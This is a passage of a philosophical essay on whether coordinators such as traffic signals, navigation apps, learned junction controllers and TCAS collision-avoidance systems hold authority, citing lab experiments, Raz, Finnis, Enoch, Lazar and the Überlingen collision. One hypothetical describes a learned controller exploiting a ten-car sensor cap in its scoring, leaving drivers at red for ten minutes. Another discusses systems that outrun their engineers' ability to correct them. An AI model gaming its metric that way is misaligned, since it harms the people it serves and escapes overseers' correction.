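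The experiment found no clear gain in payoffs, though. Average payoffs were 5.4 with good recommendations, 5.6 with the coin and 5.4 with no recommendations, and the differences among the four devices were not statistically significant. With only four sessions for each device, the tests could have missed a modest improvement. Within the good and coin groups, people who followed recommendations more often earned more. But a device that would yield 6.3 if people always obeyed yielded nearly a point less when they obeyed three times in four.

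The wording of a signal also affects how well people coordinate. Forges and Ray describe an experiment by John Duffy and two colleagues in which more people coordinated when the signals named an action than when they were codes whose meaning the players had to work out together. A red light is only a code to a driver who has never seen one, which is one reason a coordinator does better with signals people already know.

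People are much less willing to give up the choice altogether. In an experiment by Konstantinos Georgalos and colleagues, also in the survey, players could commit to a device's choice before learning what it was. Committing was the best response to a partner who committed, but both players did so in fewer than 10 per cent of pairs. About 70 per cent of the same people accepted a lottery with the same prizes when no partner was involved. Since they accepted the risk in the lottery, they were probably put off by having to depend on somebody else's commitment.

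### Recommendations from algorithms and AI systems

An AI system can send private recommendations to millions of people at once, but recent experiments have mostly tested AI advice in other settings. Rebholz and colleagues (2025) gave people algorithmic advice in two market games. In the first, 107 people set prices in competition, so each gained by undercutting the others. Advice to charge more than the competitive price raised prices for a while, but they then drifted back down. In the second, 129 people chose how much to produce, and advice to produce too little kept output low and profits high. So people sometimes keep following advice even when each of them could profit by ignoring it, which is unexpected given Duffy and Feltovich's results with very good recommendations.

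In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could either hand their pricing to a self-learning algorithm that had learned to collude or get recommendations from it that they could override. In both cases, prices were lower than when people set them without the algorithm. Participants delegated more when they could override it.

Advice from a language model may have no effect on behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how they split the money. This result may not apply to coordination problems, since giving to charity is not one.

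None of these experiments had an AI system tell one person to yield and another to go. Chatbots in ordinary use might be bad at this. If two drivers separately ask the same model whether to yield and get the same answer, they either crash or both stop. Identical answers would suit drivers choosing which side of the road to drive on, but here they need different answers. A model can break the tie only if it treats the two requests as parts of one problem. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) analyses systems that guide whole populations in this way, and treats the systems themselves as strategic players. Its baseline assumption that people follow the systems' instructions looks optimistic given the laboratory results.

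### Why a useful signal need not create a duty

People in these experiments tended to follow an arbitrary signal when it left them better off and they trusted others to follow it too. When either condition failed, they mostly went back to choosing for themselves. They seem to have treated its recommendations as information about what their partners would do, which a person can use without being obliged to obey the source.

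Someone who insists after the spinner has picked the other player wrongs that player by upsetting their reasonable expectations, since they may have relied on the spinner and now lose a dollar. The players' ratings of fairness therefore needn't mean that the spinner itself had authority. If everyone in the room had been watching a clock instead, ignoring the clock would have been wrong for the same reason, and the spinner would have mattered to nobody.

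Raz's test is whether people do better by treating a directive as binding. In a correlated equilibrium, a driver who trusts the other to obey and thinks only about payoffs will make the same decision as one who obeys without thinking, so treating the signal as binding adds nothing for that driver. It would help where the obedience condition fails, as with the very good recommendations, which were worth 6.8 to everyone if nobody took advantage of them. It could also help where people are unsure whether others will obey. The students who got good recommendations would have earned nearly a point more per round if all of them had treated the recommendations as binding.

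That gives people a reason to want a coordinator whose directives bind, but it does not show that any particular spinner, or the person spinning it, already has the right to bind them. None of the students had promised to obey, even though they could all have gained by doing so.

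## Whether a coordinator binds people or only changes their situation

Players in the laboratory followed a spinner largely because it helped them predict what their partners would do. Several legal philosophers think law coordinates people in much the same way. If they are right, every driver could have good reason to stop at a red light even though neither the light nor the city that runs it has any authority.

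### The salience objection

Suppose a country has no rule of the road, and its transport ministry announces that everyone is to keep left. The objection runs as follows:

1. The announcement makes keeping left salient.
2. Because keeping left is salient, drivers expect one another to do it, and most of them do.
3. A driver who expects the others to keep left already has an ordinary reason to keep left, which is to avoid a crash.
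4. The announcement can therefore do its work without giving anyone a duty to obey it.

The spinner experiment gives some support to the first two steps, and the third follows from the definition of a coordination problem. The conclusion needs more care, because drivers might have a duty to keep left even if they do not need one. A driver who has promised a nervous passenger to keep left has two reasons to do so, either of which would be enough. If the argument works, it shows that solving a coordination problem does not by itself give anyone a right to obedience.

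The legal philosopher Leslie Green raised this kind of objection against Finnis in *Law, Co-ordination, and the Common Good* (1983) and returned to the subject in *Law, Legitimacy, and Consent* (1989), this time targeting Raz. In a coordination problem as game theorists define it, nobody has a motive to abandon a solution that the others are following, so no authority is needed to hold people to it.

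Regan's version concerns what a directive contributes to people's reasons. Some facts matter in themselves, while others are only evidence of facts that do. Regan thinks most directives are only evidence, but allows that a coordinating directive does more, because it can make a solution salient. Even then, the directive matters only because of this effect. Regan also finds it odd for Raz to hold that the purpose of authority is to help people do what their other reasons require, and then add that its directives matter in themselves.

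### The price of milk

Enoch (2011), in *Reason-Giving and the Law*, distinguishes several ways of giving people reasons. Someone who warns an angry colleague that a row would sour relations in the department only draws attention to an existing reason. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives customers a new reason to buy less, but only by triggering their general reason to save money, just as a pedestrian who steps into the road triggers a driver's reason to stop. A request seems different. If a friend asks you to read a mediocre paper on a subject that bores you, you now have a reason to read it, and that reason seems to come from the request itself.

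Automated coordinators often give people reasons by informing them or by changing their situation. A "queue ahead" sign informs drivers. A higher electricity price in the evening gives people a reason to use less, just as a higher milk price gives them a reason to buy less. According to the salience objection, a red light also only changes the driver's situation. It affects what the crossing traffic is about to do, and because the driver already has a reason to avoid a crash, the driver now has a reason to stop.

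People can have excellent reason to follow an order from someone with no right to give it. In an example that Enoch takes from the political philosopher David Estlund, a brutal dictator's son orders you to do something, and his father will hurt innocent people if you refuse. Similarly, if a teenager broke into a junction's control system and ran the lights as a prank, giving each road a green in turn, drivers would have as much reason to stop at red as before, because the crossing traffic would still have a green. The city's authority over the junction therefore cannot come from the danger of a crash, since the teenager would then have the same authority.

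Enoch treats requests and commands as a special case of triggering, in which the speaker has certain intentions. A friend's request gives you a reason only because you already had a general reason to do small favours for friends who ask. On this reading, Raz's test identifies which general reasons for obedience people already have. An authority then binds people by changing their situation, if they already had a reason to do what it says. For traffic signals, the question is whether drivers have a standing reason to do what the signal directs, besides their reason not to crash.

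Ehrenberg argues in *You Might be an Anarchist if …* that this view commits Enoch to philosophical anarchism, the claim that law cannot create obligations. If a directive's force comes entirely from a reason people already had, the directive creates no new obligation. Enoch resists that conclusion. *Authority and reason-giving* (Enoch 2014) treats legitimate authority as the power to give people duties, and appears to accept that states have it. Part of the disagreement is about how to count reasons. A keep-left law may give drivers a new reason to keep left, or it may only make keeping left the way to act on their existing reason to avoid collisions. Which description is right hardly matters on a busy road, but it does matter if drivers could still have a reason to obey when there is no danger.

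Monti (2021) argues in *Against triggering accounts of robust reason-giving* that commands do not work by triggering. Monti objects that the triggering account cannot properly separate commands from threats, because a robber also sets out to give the victim a reason, and does so by triggering the victim's standing reason to stay alive. On Enoch's view, however, a robber gets everything they wanted if the victim treats the threat as a mere warning, whereas a request has partly failed if the other person complies only to please a boss who overheard it. Monti also argues that the account cannot explain why nobody can give reasons for belief in this way. A forecaster can show people evidence of rain, but cannot give them a reason to expect rain just by ordering them to expect it.

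Monti suggests that people who command or promise give reasons directly, with no standing reason in between. This avoids Ehrenberg's conclusion, but makes it harder to explain why a police officer's order to stop gives a driver a duty when a hitchhiker's does not. It also would not be enough to show that the traffic signal binds drivers, since somebody would still have to show that the city has the power to give such reasons and the teenager lacks it.

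### When people disagree about the best solution

The main reply to the salience objection is that it makes coordination look too easy. Finnis (1985), in *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, discusses Raz's example of a polluted river. Raz had argued in 1979 that once enough people keep a river clean, everyone has a moral reason to join in, regardless of whether a law, a campaign or a spontaneous habit got them started. That argument is close to the salience objection.

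Finnis replied that people of good will can want different things from a river. A quarter may want pure water, another quarter a free sewer, another a sewer that charges its users, and the rest limited dumping that leaves some fish alive. No scheme will achieve much unless nearly everyone complies with it, including those who think it the wrong choice, so they have to treat the choice as settled. Pre-emption is useful because it stops people from reopening the question each time they act. Salience does not have the same effect. A farmer who thinks an anti-pollution law misguided, and who loses money by it, has no reason to comply just because the law stands out.

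Finnis is right about the farmer. The third step of the objection holds only where people would rather join in than stay out, and many public schemes do not meet that condition. But Finnis bases the farmer's duty on fairness. The farmer depends on other people obeying laws they may dislike, such as the taxes that pay for farm price supports, and so should accept the law's burdens along with its benefits. Fairness may well give the farmer a duty, but Green could accept that duty and still deny that it comes from coordination. The duty also depends on what Finnis calls the "seamless web" of the law, in which burdens in one place go with benefits in another. A city's traffic signals are part of that web, but a private app that allocates parking spaces is not, so its users do not owe it compliance in return for benefits the law gives them elsewhere, such as pensions.

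How much pre-emption matters depends on whether dissenters can gain by acting alone. A side-road driver who thinks the main road gets too long a green still stops at red because of the crossing traffic. A charging schedule for households that share a transformer is less secure. Suppose the transformer can charge six of their twelve cars at once, with a little to spare, and the grid controller gives six cars the evening and six the small hours. A household that resents its late slot can plug in at six in the evening, and one extra car does no damage. If four households do this on the same evening, the transformer fails. The schedule will not last long unless people stop asking every night whether their slot is fair.

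Raz's point about recognising shared problems does not answer the objection because, as Regan noted, it does not make directives matter in themselves. A controller that detects an overloaded transformer provides important information, but providing it is not the same as giving anyone a duty.

### An instruction that half the subjects ignore

Suppose screens in a station's foot tunnel start displaying instructions to keep left, and after a week half of the walkers do. Under the payoffs in the keep-left table, a walker who expects half of the others to keep left does equally well on either side, so the screens provide no ordinary reason to obey. Raz agrees that people may ignore a scheme that fails to catch on, but he thinks a scheme can bind them before anyone knows whether it will catch on. In *The Obligation to Obey*, Raz (1985) imagines a stretch of countryside where so many people hold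 barbecues that one more makes no difference. The government bans barbecues except in a few designated places, and Raz thinks there is a duty to obey because the ban might reverse the trend.

The salience objection can explain part of this, since one person's restraint may achieve more after the ban than before it. But a single picnicker or a single walker in the tunnel can hardly expect to change the trend. If the other half will keep left only once they expect a majority to do so, they may all wait for one another. If a tenth of the people ignoring the screens start to treat them as binding, compliance rises from 50 to 55 per cent, and once the rest notice, they have an ordinary reason to follow.

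Believing that the screens bind people could therefore start a scheme that salience alone had failed to start, but that does not make the belief true. Regan objects to a similar argument about consent, because showing that it would be good if consent bound people does not prove that it does. The belief can also leave those who hold it worse off. If only 30 per cent of walkers had kept left, the few who felt bound by the screens would have spent the week bumping into people.

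### Two systems that disagree

Coordinators can also conflict, as pilots have found when a controller and a cockpit system gave them opposite instructions. Two navigation apps might manage the narrow lane in Aumann's game, with one telling northbound drivers to go and southbound drivers to yield, and the other telling them the reverse. If 60 per cent of southbound drivers use the first app and yield, while the rest use the second and go, then for a northbound driver whom the first app tells to go, going is worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 and yielding is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. Either app could prevent every crash if all drivers used and obeyed it. With both in use, this driver does better to ignore the instruction, so on Raz's test the app has no authority to give it.

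The drivers need some way to decide which app takes precedence. On the salience view, anything that makes one app stand out is enough, and a law naming one would be just an unusually conspicuous signal. But an app might stand out because its firm has a larger advertising budget. Salience could then explain why drivers follow the app, but it wouldn't establish whether the firm had the right to decide who waits.

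Finnis's account of law is more helpful. He too says that law has authority because of its salience, but he means that people can look to it to solve almost any coordination problem, and that it gives them grounds for doing so. Those grounds include stable rules and procedures that limit arbitrary or self-interested decisions. A navigation firm might offer similar grounds, but a large market share would not be enough.

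### Small mistakes and the empty road

In *Because I Said So*, Edmundson uses another of Estlund's examples to separate authority from mere leadership. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells a passenger to fetch bandages for the injured, but the passenger knows that the injured need water more. Estlund thinks it would be wrong for the passenger to fetch water instead, as long as the attendant's error is modest. If a child with a booming voice had called for the bandages, the passengers might have good reason to follow the child's lead, since everyone heard the call and they need to work together. But a passenger who knew better would have no reason to go along with the child's mistake.

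Edmundson concludes that if anyone has authority, following their directions must have some value of its own, even when another act would do more good. He leaves open whether anyone has authority, and admits that fetching the bandages might be "contemptibly sycophantic".

A coordinator without superior wisdom seems much like the child. The people it coordinates have reason to tolerate its mistakes while others rely on them to follow it. For example, drivers have reason to stop at a badly timed red light because drivers on the other road have a green light and expect them to stop. We still need to explain why anyone should tolerate a mistake when nobody else is relying on them.

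In *Challenging Authority*, Hurd (1991) describes a case that Raz and Regan had also discussed. A driver waits at a red light on a deserted boulevard at two in the morning, though the night is clear and nothing is moving. Hurd's explanation is that the light seems to be a command. Advice to stop would only be evidence of some other reason, such as oncoming traffic, and the driver can see that there is none. A request would add a reason that the driver could weigh against getting home. A command is supposed to rule out that sort of weighing.

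Hurd also argues that this idea of a command is incoherent, because rational people act on the balance of reasons as they see it. On that view the law has theoretical authority at most, and a red light is at best evidence that a driver ought to wait. The salience objection leads to much the same result. When nobody is coming, nobody's plans depend on what the driver does, so the ordinary reason to stop is gone.

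Raz's test gives a less definite answer. A driver who thinks again at every red light will sometimes be wrong about the road being empty. Suppose the driver misses a cyclist without lights once in 10,000 times, and each wait lasts 30 seconds. Always waiting would then mean about 83 hours of waiting for every such mistake it prevented. Many people would wait that long to avoid hitting a cyclist, and they would act better on their own reasons by never reconsidering. The argument weakens as the driver's view of the road improves, and on a straight, well-lit road there may be no risk of this mistake.

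Raz suspended judgement on whether a directive still binds when it is clearly mistaken. Regan saw no good reason to hesitate. If the authority usually decides such matters better than its subjects, and if that ever makes its directives matter in themselves, then its clearly mistaken directives should matter in themselves too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a middle position that some philosophers take. They hold that a directive creates only a presumption against reconsidering, which people may set aside when they know enough. This seems the best account of the empty road case. The driver could go when the whole junction is in view, but not when a hedge hides the corner. An operator who doesn't want drivers to make that decision can install a sensor that turns the light green.

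### Wrongs without harm

Driving through a red light into traffic is wrong on either view, because it endangers people. The dispute matters when disobedience does no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people have an obligation not to walk on someone's lawn without consent, even though the reason not to may be trivial. The owner can complain even if the grass is undamaged.

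At the empty junction, it is hard to find anyone in the lawn owner's position. Other drivers might object that they wait at empty junctions, but this driver gained nothing from their waiting. The city might claim the right to manage the junction, as the owner does the lawn, but that assumes the authority it needs to prove. If people are watching, disobedience may encourage them to disobey where it does matter, and Raz thinks there can be a duty not to undermine a decent government's ability to do good. But he says such a duty does not show that the government has authority over the matter, since a foreign state could have the same duty.

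The household that plugs in early is easier to fault. The transformer can handle a seventh car only because the other late households are keeping to their slots. The early household does no damage, but it treats the others unfairly by using capacity that their restraint left free. The neighbours could make the same complaint if they had drawn up the rota themselves, so the complaint does not depend on the controller having authority.

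The answer affects what operators may do to people who disobey. As Edmundson notes, someone who fails in a duty does wrong and may face anything from resentment to punishment, whereas people often ignore ordinary reasons without doing wrong. A city that uses a camera to fine the driver at two in the morning treats waiting as a duty. Raz observes that one can penalise people without having authority over them, but his examples are murderers and neglectful parents, who have broken moral duties that would exist without any law. If the light did not bind the driver, the city would be fining someone who had done nothing wrong in order to keep a useful rule simple. It might be able to justify the fine, but the fact that the light was red would not be enough.

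## Whether the machine or its operator holds the authority

A driver fined for running a red light at an empty junction can dispute the fine with the city that operates the light. If the light binds drivers, something must have the authority to bind them. A coordinating system might have original authority, which means its directives bind people because of its own qualities. It might instead have transmitted authority, which means its directives bind people because a body that already has authority has adopted them. Or perhaps nobody has authority, and people just have good reason to follow a useful signal.

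Whether the machine or its operator holds the authority may differ between systems. A city's ordinary traffic signal runs on a timer, whereas a private firm's navigation service spreads traffic by sending drivers along different routes. A third, hypothetical system is a learned controller that the city puts in charge of another junction. Its engineers scored it on queue length in a simulator whose sensors could count no more than ten cars on each road. An eleventh waiting car does not affect the score, so the controller sometimes holds one road at red for ten minutes while it keeps the others clear, which nobody foresaw.

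### What a machine seems to lack

Adams's *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority* contrasts two ways of giving a driver a duty to stop. A pedestrian can do it by stepping into a crosswalk. A traffic officer does it by expressing an intention to impose the duty, and the order works only if the driver recognises that intention and doesn't, for example, take it for a joke. Intention is also crucial to Enoch's account of commands, according to Kokešová's *Robust Reason-Giving vs. Mere Triggering Reason-Giving* (2023). A timer has no intentions. The learned controller may in some sense aim at short queues, but it does not aim to give anyone a duty. Unless somebody else supplies the intention, a red light gives drivers a duty more like the pedestrian does than like the officer does.

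Darwall would object that a machine lacks the standing to make demands. If you tread on somebody's foot, they can not only point out that pain is bad but also demand that you move, and blame you if you refuse. Darwall thinks duties always involve this kind of accountability, which requires each side to recognise the other as someone who can make and answer demands. A camera at the junction can record an offence, but it cannot accept a bleeding passenger as an excuse, and it makes no sense to blame the controller for a ten-minute wait.

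*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) considers whether authority requires moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack. If it does, an AI system giving orders would resemble a child who orders her older siblings about. They might play along, but they would have no obligation to obey. The paper leaves the question open. It also imagines an AI teacher so capable that students feel obliged to follow its instructions, and not only because it represents the school. Students could easily come to feel this way, but that would show only that the AI teacher had de facto authority. A student with a complaint about the homework would still have to take it to the school.

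Adams sets four conditions for having authority over someone:

- **Duty:** the subject already has a duty important enough to override their right to decide for themselves.
- **Precedence:** the authority passes Raz's test with respect to that duty.
- **Acceptance:** the authority understands and accepts the responsibility of command.
- **Trustworthiness:** the authority is competent and committed to the right reasons, to a degree that matches how vulnerable the subject becomes by deferring.

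A traffic signal can meet the first two, since drivers have a duty not to injure one another and fulfil it better by following the lights. But it cannot accept responsibility and is not committed to anything. Adams explains why this matters with the story that Kant's neighbours set their routines by his daily walk. They could hardly blame him for staying at home if he did not know that they relied on him, but they could if he had demanded that they do so. Everyone at a junction is required to rely on the traffic signal, so somebody should have to answer for its failures.

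Coordination fits the precedence condition less neatly than expertise does. Adams imagines two hikers who find injured strangers far from help. If one hiker is a doctor, she has authority over the other. If neither has medical training, they still need to coordinate, but Adams thinks that neither may command the other, because following the other's commands is no more likely to help than using one's own judgement. This seems to overlook that they might both do better with either of them in charge than if they keep getting in each other's way. But each would then have an equally good claim to take charge. The need to coordinate shows that somebody should give directions but, unlike expertise, doesn't show who. If a coordinator has no superior wisdom, something else has to explain why it may give directions and a rival may not.

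### Authority that an operator passes on

Most officials are in a similar position, and Adams argues that their authority comes from the institution. A bureaucrat need not be personally trustworthy as long as the whole system is, including the rules that keep officials from abusing their positions. An official can even exercise authority by accidentally stamping an order, because the intention comes from the institution's rules rather than the official's state of mind.

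The same reasoning works for the timer. The law requires drivers to obey traffic lights, and the city decides where to put them. The intention to bind drivers is in the law, and the light works like the official's stamp. The city can also accept excuses, answer complaints and cancel fines. Transmitted authority therefore explains the public signal's authority well, and it explains why the teenager who took over a junction's lights had none, although drivers had just as much reason to stop. But a signal can transmit only the authority the city already has, so installing a light at an empty junction does not give the city authority to keep a driver waiting there if it had none before.

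The learned controller is harder to place, because nobody decided on a ten-minute red. Like an official and unlike a stamp, it makes choices that the institution did not foresee. An official can answer for such choices, but the controller, like a stamp, cannot.

The city could deal with this by adopting the controller's choices in advance, within limits. Suppose it required drivers to obey any sequence of lights that kept crossing traffic apart and held nobody for more than three minutes. It would then have accepted responsibility for thousands of sequences that no engineer had examined. The ten-minute red would lose the city's authority after three minutes, though a driver would still have excellent reason to wait while the crossing traffic had a green. If the city set no limits, it would be hard to believe that it had accepted responsibility for whatever the controller might do, because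 accepting responsibility takes some understanding of what one is accepting.

A controller could also become too independent for this arrangement to work. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) suggests that a system applying pre-programmed rules may be only a tool through which the people who installed it exercise power. But a system may exercise power itself if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works at a speed and scale beyond anyone's effective control. Lazar defines power as the ability to affect people's interests, options or beliefs, which is not the same as authority. The controller at one junction hardly qualifies, since an engineer can cap its waits or put the timer back. A controller that ran a thousand junctions in ways its engineers could neither follow nor correct might qualify. The city could then no longer credibly claim the controller's choices as its own,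 and the controller still couldn't answer for them, so it would have more power with less authority behind it.

### A navigation service

Adams introduces the duty condition partly to deal with cases like Darwall's financial adviser, along with personal trainers, cooking instructors and reliable computers. People often do better by following a navigation service than by choosing their own route, but they rarely have a duty to take the quickest one. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) similarly argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that being good at planning efficient travel itineraries or picking the fastest supermarket queue does not entitle someone to make those decisions for anybody else.

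Drivers may have good reason to follow a navigation firm's routes if these benefit everyone by spreading the traffic, but the firm has no right to their obedience. A good cause does not give an organisation that right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amnesty International may not demand dues from people who have never joined, even if the dues would clearly help to protect human rights. The encyclopedia also describes a board meeting at which the chair proposes a date for the next meeting and takes silence as agreement. If a window washer swings in and makes the same proposal, the board's silence commits nobody. The navigation firm is in much the same position as the window washer.

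Consent can make a routing service's instructions binding. Suppose a delivery company orders its couriers to follow the service's routes, and their contracts require them to obey reasonable instructions. The service then transmits the employer's authority, so a courier can be bound to follow a route that a commuter is free to ignore. The commuter may have accepted the service's terms of use, but agreeing to use a service is different from agreeing to obey it. Stone and Mittelstadt think valid consent also requires adequate information and reasonable alternatives, and that it can justify automated decisions only where little is at stake.

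An emergency might also give the firm some authority. Suppose a wildfire is approaching a town, and only the service can spread the cars over the roads out. Drivers have a duty not to block one another's escape, and they would fulfil it better by following their assigned routes. On Adams's account, the firm could then have authority over them without a public mandate, just as the doctor has authority over her fellow hiker. But the firm would have to accept the responsibility, which it declines if its terms say that drivers follow its routes at their own risk. It would also have to be trying to get people out. Adams denies authority to a doctor who is more interested in studying hiking injuries than in treating them, and a firm that used the evacuation mainly to test a new routing method would lack authority for the same reason.

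### Why good results are not enough

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that power over other people needs more than a good purpose. It exposes them to the risk of wrongful interference, puts them in an unequal relationship with whoever holds it, and can leave a community with little say in how it lives. Good results may outweigh these objections, but they do not answer them. Answering them also requires the right people to exercise the power (proper authority) and to do so in the right way (procedural legitimacy). Lazar grounds authority to govern in democratic authorisation.

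During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google designed the Bluetooth system that contact-tracing apps needed to work well on most phones. They chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support human contact tracers. Lazar argues that even if the companies struck the right balance, democratic health authorities should have made the decision. A navigation firm makes a similar choice when it decides how many minutes drivers must save to justify sending them down a quiet street, whose residents may never have installed the app. Each diversion matters little, but Lazar points out that small effects on very many people can add up to a great deal of power.

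This argument conflicts with Raz's test, which measures only how well people act on their reasons. Schelling's bystander had no mandate to direct traffic, and few drivers would have wanted to see one. Lazar can allow for that because he holds that the requirements are much looser when the stakes are low and nobody is governing anyone. The bystander cleared one jam and could not make anyone comply. A body that sets the rules for a whole city's traffic every day needs a better justification for being the one to decide.

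Procedure is a particular problem for learned systems. Lazar expects those who govern to apply rules consistently, explain their decisions, let people challenge them and face dismissal for persistent misconduct. He raises the possibility that complex machine-learning systems inherently cannot meet such standards. He is more hopeful in his 2022 paper, where he asks only for enough explanation of the whole decision system that a reasonably competent citizen could tell whether it has proper authority and follows proper procedures, not for an account of every calculation. The city could publish the learned controller's scoring rule, the limits of its sensors and the results of tests in heavy traffic. A resident who read that the sensors stopped counting at ten cars might well have predicted the ten-minute red light.

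Lazar also requires a record that traces each decision back through the people who made it to the public that authorised them. He imagines a town that secretly deputises 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up litter, you cannot tell whether the order comes from a constable or an impostor, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. Traffic lights mostly avoid this problem because drivers know who puts them up.

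The record can also lack an earlier decision, made when the system was designed. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that holders of a legitimate power need no new justification to automate it, so a city that may time its signals by hand may also use a timer. But automation often gives outside experts a say in policy. Their example is COMPAS, a risk-assessment program that gave its developer, Northpointe, influence over whether American defendants stayed in jail before trial. If a contractor chose to score the junction's controller on queue length and the council never noticed, the city has not authorised one of the most important decisions behind its signal.

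A public body can authorise a private operator without taking over its technical work. Stone and Mittelstadt compare this with insurance, where legislatures and regulators set the conditions for firms to operate but do not decide individual premiums. A city could limit how much traffic a navigation service may send past schools, and give the service's road closures legal force during a flood. The firm would pass on the city's authority within those terms.

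A firm without such a mandate can still meet many of the other requirements. It can accept responsibility for its routes, hire competent engineers, publish its rules and hear appeals. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, points to Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. He argues that such procedures can make the use of private power less arbitrary, but cannot justify the company having that power. He uses "legitimacy" for public recognition, which is closer to de facto authority, but the argument also applies to legitimate authority. A commuter who has never agreed to obey a navigation firm remains free, in ordinary traffic, to take another road, however fairly the firm handles complaints.

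## A clear case: automatic collision avoidance between aircraft

Airline pilots follow instructions from an automated coordinator that can override an air traffic controller. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects that another aircraft is about to come dangerously close and instructs the crew to climb or descend. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the United States has required TCAS on airliners carrying more than 30 passengers since 1994, and Europe has required it on smaller airliners too since 2005. In 2001 and again in 2002, TCAS and a controller gave a crew opposite instructions, and the rules were unclear about which to follow.

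### How TCAS works

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of the second of those cases, describes the system in detail. It works as follows:

1. **Tracking.** Every airliner has a transponder, a radio that replies automatically when another radio interrogates it. TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft. The reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, the delay before it arrives shows the distance, and a directional antenna gives a rough bearing.
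2. **Timing.** Once a second, TCAS recalculates how long the two aircraft have until their closest approach, which is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. Aircraft 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots have 36 seconds.
3. **Warning.** If they are also likely to pass at nearly the same height, TCAS issues a "traffic advisory", at about 48 seconds for aircraft at cruising altitude. The crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet.
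4. **Instruction.** At about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory". A recorded voice calls "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", and a cockpit display marks the required rate, normally 1,500 feet a minute. The pilot has five seconds to begin.
5. **Coordination.** If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both units pick the same direction at once, the one whose aircraft has the higher identification number switches.
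6. **Correction.** TCAS can call for a faster climb or descent, or reverse its instruction. When the danger has passed it announces "clear of conflict", and the crew return to the altitude the controller gave them.

The two aircraft always have different identification numbers, so two identical machines facing the same problem can still give different answers. The number has nothing to do with which aircraft ought to climb and serves only as a tie-breaker. Two drivers who separately asked the same chatbot whether to yield would not have one.

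### ACAS X

Engineers wrote the rules in TCAS by hand, including the 35-second threshold. In a newer system, ACAS X, a computer works out the best instruction for each situation in advance. (ACAS, for "airborne collision avoidance system", is the international name for this kind of equipment.) Its designers supply a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and pilots respond, and a cost for each bad outcome. The computer then solves an equation of this form:

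Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × minₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current situation, including the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds and the time left, and a is a possible instruction, which may be to do nothing. C(s, a) is the immediate cost of that instruction. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the last term is the expected cost from there on if the system always chooses the instruction a′ with the lowest expected cost. The computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach, when it is clear whether the aircraft have collided, to produce a large table of costs, which the aircraft carries. In flight, ACAS X measures the situation imperfectly, so it averages the costs over the situations that fit the measurements, weighted by their probability, and picks the instruction with the lowest average.

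Suppose that the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an alert. An alert is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of collision by more than one percentage point. If the designers halved the penalty for an alert, pilots would get more warnings, many of them needless. So ACAS X depends on a judgement about how much nuisance is worth accepting for safety, though passengers and pilots have little reason to disagree about it. Nobody wrote a rule for any particular encounter, so an engineer who wants to know why a crew had to descend must look at the penalties and the model.

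Standards bodies in the United States and Europe published the specification for the airliner version in 2018. This version can coordinate with TCAS, so airlines can adopt it one aircraft at a time, but most airliners still had TCAS in the mid-2020s. International rules require TCAS II version 7.1, which became compulsory for new aircraft in 2014 and for older ones in 2017, according to the FAA.

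### A near miss and a collision

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 with 427 people aboard was climbing towards the path of one of the airline's DC-10s, which was cruising at 37,000 feet with 250 aboard. When an alarm went off, a trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend, but mixed up the flight numbers and told the 747 instead. The 747's captain had just started to comply when TCAS issued an instruction to climb, but the captain kept descending. The DC-10's crew also descended, following the instruction from their own TCAS. A supervisor then ordered flight 957 to descend, but there was no flight 957 in the area.

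The captain estimated that the two aircraft missed each other by about 10 metres. The 747 dived so sharply at the last moment that people and trolleys flew into the air, and 100 people were hurt, nine of them seriously. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission found that the captain believed the controller had a complete picture of the traffic. The captain had already cut the engines' power, doubted that the 747 could climb well at that height, and could see the DC-10, which appeared to be flying level.

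The Commission published its report on 12 July 2002. Eleven days earlier, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels had collided at night above Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had been cruising at 36,000 feet under one controller in Zurich, who was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation. The other controller on duty had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled a visual conflict alarm and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to reach Zurich by phone.

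The BFU reconstructed the last minute from the recorders:

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gave both crews a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend; both aircraft started down |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down |
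| 29 | The controller repeated the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent", which the controller did not notice |
| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet |

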